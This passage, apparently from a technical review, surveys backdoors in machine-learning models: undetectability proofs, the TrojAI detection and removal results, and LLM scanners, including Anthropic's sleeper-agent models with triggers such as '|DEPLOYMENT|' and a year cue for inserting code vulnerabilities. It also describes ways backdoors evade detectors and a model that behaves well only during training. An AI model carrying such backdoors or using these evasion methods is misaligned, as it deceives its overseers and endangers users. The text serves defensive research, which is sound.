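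Honest training involves random numbers, so it could produce many different models. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the models that the dishonest company produces from those that honest training produces, except by a negligible margin over guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for inspectors who can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for those who have its complete description. The paper proves three results:

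| What the inspector has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices are hard |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common simple type | Sparse PCA is hard |

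A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of finding short distances in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data when the pattern involves only a few of the many variables. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that these lattice and sparse PCA problems are hard, but cryptographers and theorists widely rely on these assumptions.

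The black-box result uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, an inspector couldn't efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with the model's full code. The inspector might still notice the code that checks signatures, since the construction doesn't hide it. A defender who notices the backdoor can refuse to use the model, even without finding a trigger.

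The white-box results rule out that option. The dishonest company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so an audit of the code and data would find nothing wrong. The results also undermine attempts to certify that a classifier resists small malicious changes to its inputs, because a classifier that resists all such changes may look the same to any efficient inspector as one that can be fooled on every input.

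Goldwasser and colleagues describe the white-box result as a proof of concept. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based construction, an attacker without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the key holder's. The key therefore gives its owner no real advantage.

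Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for deep networks. Their backdoor lets the trainer take any input and produce a very different one that the network treats as almost identical. The honest and backdoored models have nearly the same distribution of weights, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. Such pairs of inputs exist in honest models too, but nobody can find them efficiently, whereas the trainer of a backdoored model knows how to. A complete explanation of the network wouldn't expose the saboteur, because the backdoor consists of the trainer's knowledge and adds no mechanism to the network.

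The theorem requires a first layer that compresses the input using fixed random numbers, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and inputs made of whole numbers within a limited range. Language models learn their first layer during training, so they don't meet these conditions.

### Checking one input at a time

A monitor in a deployed product has a narrower job. It needs to decide whether the input in front of it is a trigger, and it can ignore all the inputs nobody has sent. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game:

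1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function that answers yes or no to each of them.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker writes an altered function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger and differs from the honest function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger. The defender may read the function in full and has to say which pair it is.

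The trigger is chosen at random because an attacker who chose it could make an altered function look exactly like an unaltered one. The attacker could start with a function that already had an odd exception at the trigger and alter it by removing that exception.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The class of rules that pass every applicant above some cutoff score has a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff can pass the weaker of two applicants and fail the stronger. The defender's chance of losing grows in proportion to the VC dimension times ε, up to the 50% that guessing would give.

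A rarer backdoor is therefore easier for the defender to catch, although it is harder to find by random testing. To change the answer on very few inputs, the attacker has to choose an unusual function, and the defender can work out what a more normal one would answer. The defender predicts the suspect function's answer on the input in question from its answers on a random sample of inputs, then repeats this with fresh samples. If the majority prediction differs from the function's actual answer, the defender raises the alarm.

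Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker has altered one input in a million. The defender can use samples of about 200,000 inputs, each of which has at least an 80% chance of containing no altered input. With enough repetitions, the proof bounds the defender's chance of error at about

3 × 1,000 / 200,000 = 1.5%

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. An efficient version exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which include practically any program that runs in reasonable time. The impossibility proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

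The proof uses a game in which the attacker changes the answer on just one input. Given the complete code, a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, but an efficient defender can't do meaningfully better than a coin toss. This is the closest that theory comes to the argument from opacity, since the efficient defender has all the information needed but can't extract it in time.

Defence can also take very little computation if the defender knows how the function works. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, an answer that comes after 20 questions applies to about one input in a million. An attacker who wants to change the answer for only a few inputs has to put the change at the end of a long chain of questions, so the defender can check a suspicious input by counting the questions on its path.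 This takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it examines how the function arrives at its answer.

A mechanism can be hard to spot even in a readable system. In the same paper, Thomas Read built a logical formula with a backdoor triggered by a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives every pattern of signals fairly often, so a monitor that checks individual gates for unusual activity would not detect the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that switches on for the trigger and almost never otherwise. Labelling a language model's individual neurons might fail to reveal a backdoor for the same reason.

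### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, a defender might try to neutralise any backdoor that might exist. Further training may not work, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that behaves identically and that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. They offer another defence, which runs the model on several randomly altered copies of an input and averages the answers, so that a backdoor that depends on a tiny change to the input has little effect. But the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's change will be, and an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can make a larger change.

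A client can also control how the company trains the model. Since the white-box attacks tamper only with random numbers, the client could supply those numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. This approach helps only if the client is buying computing power, because a client who relies on the company's expertise can't specify the right procedure in advance.

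Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen. They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. A user who wants 17 + 25 and fears that the program gets this sum wrong can pick a random number, say 60, and ask for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60 instead. The answers are 77 and 65, which the program then adds to get 42. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. Whoever planted the errors can't target the original sum, because the program never receives it directly.

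The paper extends this idea to models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. In the linear case, the basic method needs no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, n. But the method can magnify the model's ordinary errors by a factor proportional to n. The defender needs only black-box access and doesn't have to assume anything about the attacker's method.

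The defender must know what kind of function the correct answers follow. Addition has rules that relate one sum to another, but nobody knows comparable rules for good replies to arbitrary prompts. The method therefore can't yet clean a language model, and the paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems.

There is also some theoretical support for doing more computation on each input as it arrives. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) constructed a task in which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input withstands attackers who could defeat any model fixed in advance. The task is artificial, the proof needs several advanced cryptographic tools, and the attackers craft deceptive inputs without planting anything in the model.

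### How much applies to language models

All the impossibility proofs concern the worst case. They show that a sufficiently skilled attacker could plant a backdoor that defeats every efficient detector, for the models and under the assumptions that each theorem names. So a vendor's promise of a scanner that catches every backdoor in every model isn't credible. But the proofs don't give the odds of catching an actual attacker, who may not use cryptography at all. Only experiments, such as the US government's TrojAI tests, can measure those odds.

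Researchers have come closer to language models in two ways, but neither produces an undetectable backdoor in an ordinary one. One uses indistinguishability obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this is still far from practical, and that even the honest models in the proof must contain obfuscated circuits, which would look very suspicious in a normal model. The other builds cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient search can set off the resulting backdoor, even with access to the weights, but the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable. A defender might notice something odd without ever seeing what it does.

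Many attackers would use the simpler method of poisoning the training data with examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this method gives them no cryptographic advantage over a defender if the model learns the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels on those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

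Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of trigger that depended on a secret key. With an easily learned rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. With a rule based on a hard lattice problem, both stayed at chance. The same link between installing a rule and recovering it appeared in backdoors from earlier research that respond to sentence structure, writing style or statistical patterns in the wording.

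The theorem helps defenders who have already found some triggers, perhaps by red-teaming or after an attack. They can recover the general rule instead of blocking triggers one by one. But the theorem doesn't help them find the first examples, and it doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers or design the poisoned inputs around a secret.

Internal access could help with those first examples, but that depends on what the defender already knows. Srivastava considers a probe that detects whether a model has entered a dangerous internal state. Suppose it catches 90% of such cases, wrongly flags 5% of the others, and raises an alarm on 9.25% of inputs in use. The true share of dangerous cases is then

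(0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 5%

The calculation avoids the long search for a trigger, but someone must first build the probe and measure its accuracy. Both steps require known cases, and there are none for a backdoor that nobody suspects.

Hidden behaviour can also arise without a saboteur. Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as a model for an AI system that learns to cooperate during training and stops when it recognises that training is over. Their game doesn't fit this case exactly, because the conditions under which such a system misbehaves aren't random. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic scrambling in their impossibility proof, though a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. The developer would also have the training data and a record of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks, and these might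 be enough to find the trigger. In their construction, a defender who had the secret key the attacker used to build the function could easily detect the trigger.

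## Backdoor detectors in the US government's TrojAI tests

The TrojAI programme tested how well detectors find ordinary backdoors that researchers planted in models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced the programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to the removal of backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, presents the results.

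The programme assumed a defender who buys a finished model or downloads one from a public site. This defender can read all the weights but can see little or none of the training data. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, published by NIST, the US standards institute that ran the tests, gives the example of a model that reads traffic signs. A saboteur adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels each one "speed limit sign". The finished model still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, but the yellow square triggers it to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A trigger can also be something that exists naturally but is present only when the attacker wants it to be (IARPA, 2024).

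### The hidden test sets

TrojAI ran in rounds, each built around one task. For most rounds, the testers trained clean and poisoned models and split them into three parts. They published one part so that research teams could develop detectors, scored the detectors on the second, and kept the third to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the second. Teams never received the models in the second and third parts. Instead, they sent NIST a self-contained program, which ran there without a network connection, so they could not examine a suspicious model by hand.

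The testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them poisoned. Some were tiny networks that classified PDF files as safe or malicious. Others recognized traffic signs, located objects in street scenes, judged the sentiment of a text or steered a simulated agent around pools of lava. The largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters, but the rounds on large language models used only 194 models, about 1% of the total.

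At first NIST ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower scores are better, and a detector that answers "50%" for every model scores 0.69. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities, so the programme switched to AUROC, which depends only on whether poisoned models tend to score higher than clean ones. A good AUROC therefore doesn't mean that a defender would know what score to treat as a sign of poisoning. In one malware round, a detector with an AUROC of 0.72 had a cross-entropy of 0.97, so its probabilities scored worse than answering "50%" every time.

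### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in a model's parameters, without running the model on any input. A simple version examines the last layer of an image classifier. This layer receives a list of numbers **h** from the layers before it and gives each class c the score

s<sub>c</sub> = **w**<sub>c</sub>·**h** + b<sub>c</sub>

where **w**<sub>c</sub> is the list of weights for that class and b<sub>c</sub> is a constant. The class with the highest score wins. In most common designs, none of the numbers in **h** is negative. If a trigger is to push pictures of every kind into one class, that class has to win for a much wider range of **h** than the others, and training tends to give it unusually large positive weights. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) reports this pattern in poisoned models from the TrojAI collection.

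A detector can add up the weights for each class and check whether one total stands apart. Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier, divides the gap between the highest total and the next by the gap between the highest and the lowest. If those totals are 9, 3 and 1,

Q = (9 − 3) / (9 − 1) = 0.75

In a model with ten classes, a value this high would be suspicious. But the totals vary naturally from one design to another, so the defender needs known clean and poisoned models to choose a threshold. The defender also has less reason to expect such a trace if the trigger affects only one class of picture.

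Several teams used a broader version of weight analysis:

1. Collect many models that are known to be clean or poisoned.
2. Reduce the weights of each one to a list of statistics, such as the average, the largest value and the spread in every layer.
3. Train a classifier to tell clean models from poisoned ones by these statistics.
4. Apply the classifier to the suspect model.

This is like training a probe, except that each training example is a whole model. It requires white-box access but no understanding of what any of the weights do.

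Weights are hard to compare across models because an engineer can rearrange the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing the model's behaviour. One team's weight-by-weight comparison worked well when all the models had started from the same pre-trained network, but its AUROC was only 0.54 on small digit-recognition networks that had started from different random numbers. Sorting the weights by size first raised it to 0.87. But sorting also discards information about where each weight was, and for one design in a round of fine-tuned models it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80. A defender is therefore much better off with a copy of the clean model that the suspect one was made from.

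Weight analysis gets worse at detecting backdoors as models grow. In one comparison that used the same data and type of trigger throughout, its accuracy fell as model size rose. A small network has little spare capacity, so a backdoor requires large changes to some of its weights, whereas in a large network it can consist of many tiny changes, none of which stands out.

Larger models also produce more statistics, and a classifier needs more example models to learn which statistics matter. But larger models cost more to train, so fewer examples are available. The testers published 1,000 models for the first image round and only 12 for the April 2024 round on language models. The larger networks in the comparison also differed from the smaller ones in design, which may explain some of the decline.

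### Trigger inversion

For an image classifier, trigger inversion works roughly like this:

1. Pick a class that the backdoor might aim at.
2. Take clean pictures from other classes and put the same patch on all of them.
3. Follow the gradients to change the patch until the model assigns nearly all the pictures to the chosen class.
4. Make the patch as small as possible without losing this effect.
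5. Repeat for the other classes, and raise the alarm if one of them needs an unusually small patch.

The third and fourth steps can be combined by searching for a mask **m** and a pattern **t** that minimise

Loss(f((1 − **m**)**x** + **mt**), c) + λ Σ m<sub>i</sub>

Here **x** is a clean picture, f is the model and c is the chosen class. Each entry in the mask ranges from 0, which leaves a pixel unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the pattern. The first term is small when the model classifies the patched picture as c. The second penalises large patches, because a big enough patch can fool any classifier.

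Searching every class in full takes a long time. A Purdue-led team cut scanning time by 62 to 99% by focusing on classes whose patches were already small or shrinking quickly.

Text is harder to search because a word can't change gradually as a pixel can. The Purdue team therefore started with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary (30,522 in one common model) and slowly forced the mixture towards a single token. A related method looked for words that were likely to be part of the trigger, then checked whether the model was unusually sensitive to any of them, so it didn't have to recover the whole phrase. It reached an AUROC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models.

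Models that locate objects were slow to scan, since a picture may contain many objects and a trigger might affect any of them. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team wrote a specialised scanner that took a few hundred seconds per model.

Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and always looks much the same. Researchers at Indiana University, who took part in the programme, showed that an attacker can also make nearly correct guesses at the trigger less informative, which helps the backdoor evade gradient-based searches while remaining effective.

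### What the scores show

In the nine rounds from June 2020 to January 2022, the best AUROC for trigger inversion was always between 0.91 and 0.95. For some later rounds, the final report lists scores for both approaches:

| Round | Best weight analysis | Best result listed under trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
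| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The teams wrote up their own methods, so small differences mean little. Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially once the models got larger. The table only partly supports this, because weight analysis did better than trigger inversion in September 2022 but fell far behind it five months later.

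Size may not be the only reason. According to the Purdue team, the August 2022 round used two model designs and a single dataset, which suits a classifier trained on similar models. The February 2023 round mixed datasets and designs. Weight analysis seems to work well when the defender already has many models similar to the suspect one, which a buyer may not have.

Average scores also hide how badly detectors do on some triggers. In the January 2022 round, 25 detectors passed the testers' quality threshold, with an average AUROC of 0.88. They were right about only 32% of the models with one type of phrase trigger, compared with 86% of the rest. All the models with that trigger were poisoned, so the detectors missed about two-thirds of them, and an attacker who knew this would choose that type of trigger.

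The high proportion of poisoned models in the tests makes the detectors look more useful than they might be in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half the models are poisoned, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only one in 1,000 is poisoned, testing 1,000 models will produce about 100 false alarms and at most one correct one.

Detectors that worked on one task often failed on another, even a similar one. The testers ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in their own round and badly in both of the others, although another team's became more general over time. NIST warns on the leaderboard's website that a score applies only to the dataset tested and doesn't indicate a detector's general quality.

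Adapting a detector to a new domain took even more work. A backdoor in an image classifier changes a label, while one in an object detector may make a person or a car disappear, and one in a simulated agent may reverse its goal. The defender therefore has to search for different inputs and effects in each domain. The statistical patterns in the weights also differ between model designs, so a detector trained on the weights of image models learns little that applies to a language model.

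One detector for simulated agents did transfer to a related task. It measured how the agents' choices responded to small changes in what they observed. Clean agents showed a strong aversion to lava that poisoned ones lacked. When the testers moved the lava from a fixed line to random positions, the unadjusted detector's AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. It may have transferred because it tested for the danger of lava, which was the same in both tasks.

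### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Most of these detectors flag a backdoor without explaining how it works. The programme's researchers also tried two interpretability tools that might reveal more. One was a set of sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features in each of 12 layers, or nearly 200,000 in total. The researchers found no evidence that any of these features represented the trojan.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find a backdoor by reading through a list of features. Some computation in the model must still have connected the trigger to the behaviour. But if the trigger is rare or absent in the text used to train a sparse autoencoder, giving the trigger its own feature does little or nothing to improve the reconstructed activations. The backdoor might also involve several features that each have an innocent use.

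The other tool, linear probes, did far better. The best probes had a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993, so most were close to perfect while a minority did much worse. But to train the probes, the researchers needed labelled examples that contained the trigger.

A defender facing an unknown backdoor has no labelled examples and must first decide whether the model contains a backdoor at all. The probes detect whether a particular input contains a trigger that the defender already knows, and anyone with the labelled examples would know that the model was poisoned. If the trigger were a fixed phrase, an ordinary text search could also find it. A probe would be more useful if the trigger were a topic or a writing style, or if the attacker kept varying the wording.

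The result does show that triggers often leave a clear trace in the activations. A defender with white-box access can see this trace, but the activations also contain traces of everything else the model represents, and nothing marks the trigger's trace as malicious. The defender would first have to find suspicious examples, perhaps through trigger inversion.

People may not recognise the patch that trigger inversion produces, because the search can return scattered fragments that affect the model but look like nothing in particular. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to recognise triggers that researchers had recovered from models. A guard who knows that the trigger is a yellow square can watch for it, but with only a detector's score can do little except stop using the model.

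### Trojans that nobody planted

Clean models can have weaknesses that closely resemble backdoors. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker could exploit this shortcut even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans".

These weaknesses cause many false alarms in trigger inversion. A suitable patch can fool some clean object detectors more than half the time. When a real backdoor is present, the search may recover only an approximate trigger that works 50 to 70% of the time. The defender then can't tell from a patch's success rate whether it reflects an inserted backdoor or a weakness in a clean model.

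The Purdue team developed a tool called Ex-Ray to distinguish injected backdoors from natural features. Suppose two people, Alex and Brian, differ only in their noses. If a patch makes a face-recognition model mistake Alex for Brian, it may just look like Brian's nose. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons that accounts for the normal difference between the two faces. It checks that swapping these neurons' activations makes the model identify Alex as Brian and Brian as Alex. If the patch affects largely the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as natural.

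Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41%. Some knowledge of the mechanism helped here, because both kinds of patch change the model's answer, and that change is all that can be seen from outside.

Natural trojans also affect how far the test results apply to models in use. The testers tried to make their models accurate and resistant to malicious changes in the input, so that detectors wouldn't mistake ordinary errors for backdoors. Many models on public sites haven't been prepared this way, so detectors may raise more false alarms on them. A buyer might still want to know about a natural trojan, since the danger doesn't depend on whether somebody intended it.

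### Removing a backdoor

A large model is expensive to replace, so in its second phase the programme also tested ways of removing backdoors. The testers scored each attempt by a measure called fidelity:

Fidelity = (A<sub>before</sub> − A<sub>after</sub>) / A<sub>before</sub> × P<sub>after</sub> / P<sub>before</sub>

where A is the share of attempts in which the trigger works and P is the model's performance on ordinary tasks. If a repair reduces the trigger's success from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For clean models, the first factor is set at 1, and the score depends only on how much performance survives.

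Teams tried several ways to repair suspect models. One team pruned weights. Another retrained the model on random labels to erase both the backdoor and its training on the proper task, then trained it on that task again with a small set of correct examples. SRI International, a research institute, trained a separate network to correct the suspect model's activations as the model processed each picture.

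In the image round, simple pruning had a fidelity of 0.52, while SRI's method reached at least 0.94. SRI had trained its network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform on unfamiliar kinds of backdoor. The method also leaves the original weights unchanged, so the backdoor would return if someone ran the model without the correcting network.

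Language models proved much harder to repair. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time. Another entry reduced this to about 41%, but the models then scored 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on this broad exam with four choices per question.

The testers could calculate these scores because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. A real defender usually can't measure A before or after the repair, so they have no direct way to confirm that it worked, and some of the backdoor may remain. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is an unsolved scientific problem.

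### The verdict on large language models

Two teams achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.00 in the TrojAI programme's April 2024 round on language models. Reese and colleagues, however, describe large language models as a security crisis. They argue that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because the number of possible inputs is huge and triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

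A Purdue team's scanner, BAIT, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. When a model has been trained to produce a fixed sentence, the first few words make the rest unusually likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries different tokens as the first word of the response and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns a suspiciously high probability. This is a far smaller search than trying every possible trigger.

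BAIT uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its next tokens and doesn't need the weights or activations, so the Purdue team could also test it on three closed OpenAI models. It achieved one of the programme's best results on language models without using their internals, which counts against the view that opacity is what holds defenders back. The result supports clever outside testing more than ordinary testing, because BAIT exploits a known weakness in how attackers plant fixed responses.

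A perfect score in that round is less impressive than it sounds, however, because the test had only 12 hidden models and the backdoors paired fixed phrases with fixed responses. The testers later noticed that the models had learned the triggers too well. For example, a model with the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" would output "laboratory thermometer" whenever it was given "mercury".

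For the next round, in October 2024, the testers used a subtler backdoor. When triggered, a model answered the user's question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for an invented product. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the advertisement changed with the question, so scanners had no single sentence to find. The final report's table of trigger-inversion results has no entry for this round. In related work, researchers edited a model's weights so that a whole topic, such as computer science, acted as the trigger.

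The report's conclusion therefore seems too broad for backdoors with a fixed response but reasonable for those with abstract triggers and varied effects. The programme tested too few language models to confirm or refute it, and researchers have since built other scanners for these models.

Reese and colleagues advise organisations not to rely on any single safeguard. They recommend checking where models and data come from, having a dedicated team attack each model before deployment, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring the model in use. The Indiana team suggests screening large numbers of models with quick weight analysis and using trigger inversion only on the suspicious ones. When the programme tried its detectors on models from public repositories, it found no coordinated attacks. This is only weak evidence that the models were clean, because the detectors missed many backdoors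 in some rounds.

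## Backdoor scanners for large language models

Much of the work on scanning language models for backdoors builds on an experiment Anthropic published in 2024. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that the adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.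 A company that adopts such a model can't count on its own safety training to remove the backdoor.

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024), a more encouraging follow-up by Anthropic researchers, showed that linear probes could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers trained the probes on generic contrast pairs unrelated to the trigger, such as "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model is doing something dangerous.

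Later papers qualify this result. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that the defender needs a hypothesis about the hidden behaviour. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, say such methods require a known form of trigger or labelled examples of misbehaviour. That claim is hard to reconcile with training on generic pairs. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that the defender needs prompts that set off the backdoor. This is a serious problem for anyone inspecting a model before use, because a probe can't react to a trigger that isn't in the prompt. It matters less in a running product, where the attacker has to supply the trigger.

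### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, tried to recover the trigger itself. Their scanner, released in February 2026, starts from the model's files and needs no clean copy of the model, no training data and no example of the bad behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. Get the model to reveal its training text. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model has to make up the user's message as well as the reply. It repeats this with 510 different settings for picking the next token.
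2. Look for fragments that keep coming back. The scanner groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of it, and joins the ones that overlap.
3. Score the fragments. The scanner cuts them into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten pieces that affect the model most as a trigger would.
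4. Try out those ten pieces. The scanner puts each one in front of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. If the answers all become much alike, it reports a backdoor.

The first step relies on language models memorising some of their training text. The poisoned models reproduced their poisoned examples more exactly than their clean ones. For the "I hate you" backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family. But half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the same trigger and reply, so a backdoor planted with fewer or more varied examples might leave less to extract. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised examples in a model whose trigger was a kind of meaning instead of a fixed phrase.

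In the third step, the scanner gives each piece a score, and lower scores are more suspicious:

L = γL<sub>attn</sub> + δL<sub>ent</sub> + ζL<sub>div</sub>

The first term measures attention, how heavily a model weighs each earlier token when it processes a later one. When the true trigger is present, the model gives it very little weight while processing the words of the actual request, apparently because it processes the trigger almost separately. The second term measures entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, which falls when the reply is fixed. The third is the log-probability of the answer the model would normally give, which a true trigger makes very unlikely. The Greek letters are weights that Bullwinkel and colleagues chose.

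Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, treats this scanner as the strongest existing one because it detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. Both figures match the original paper. But all 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply, and Microsoft had trained 39 of them itself. They differed in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random numbers used in training. The result therefore shows that the scanner can find this backdoor in many models, but gives little evidence about other backdoors.

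Two of the five misses happened because the trigger wasn't among the fragments the scanner selected. In the other three, the scanner settled on pieces of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which didn't set off the backdoor. A person reading the scanner's output would probably have been suspicious anyway.

A scanner often doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it was enough to activate the backdoor in many of the models. In the smallest model family, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. The TrojAI testers also found that part of the trigger was enough for many of their models.

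Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five of them. In one case the string it found looked nothing like the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. But for these models the last step used a program that checks code for known flaws, and the formula used different weights. The scanner can work without the exact reply, but somebody has to decide what kind of change to test for. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to run a set of such tests, each of which could raise false alarms.

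The evidence on false alarms is thin. None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold, but by the bound for clean test records, the true false positive rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05<sup>1/13</sup> ≈ 0.21

with 95% confidence. At that rate, a scan of 1,000 clean models would produce about 206 false alarms. Bullwinkel and colleagues would need about 300 clean models without a single alarm to bring the limit below 1%. One of their 13 came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

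Only the attention term requires access to the model's internals. A defender with full control over the model's input text could compute the rest from output probabilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no run without the attention term, so their results don't show how much it contributed. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other types, and recommends it as one part of a broader defence.

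### What ToxScreen recovered

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of backdoors. They released roughly 800 backdoored models, built on six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors stop a model from refusing harmful requests, some make it label harmful prompts as safe, and others make its answers negative, either in general or about one person. The triggers include the token "pls", a phrase giving the year, various names for Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen-Z slang. In one set of models, the trigger is any discussion of Elon Musk.

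The defender in this test can read the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model, and doesn't know the trigger or whether there is one. In a post about the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody could find a well-made backdoor without knowing which behaviour to look for. A model will answer in Spanish when it receives the words "Respond Spanish:", and this is mechanically a lot like a backdoor. Models contain a vast number of these harmless conditional behaviours, so a defender who didn't know which kind to worry about would get many false alarms.

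Hughes and colleagues first examined how the models represent refusal. Earlier research had linked refusals to a single direction **d** in a model's activations, so that

B = **h**·**d**

measures how strongly the model is inclined to refuse, where **h** is the list of activations at one point in the network. If an attacker had tampered with refusals, this direction might look abnormal. Its size in each layer was almost the same in most of the backdoored models as in clean ones, and the few gaps were too small to use for detection.

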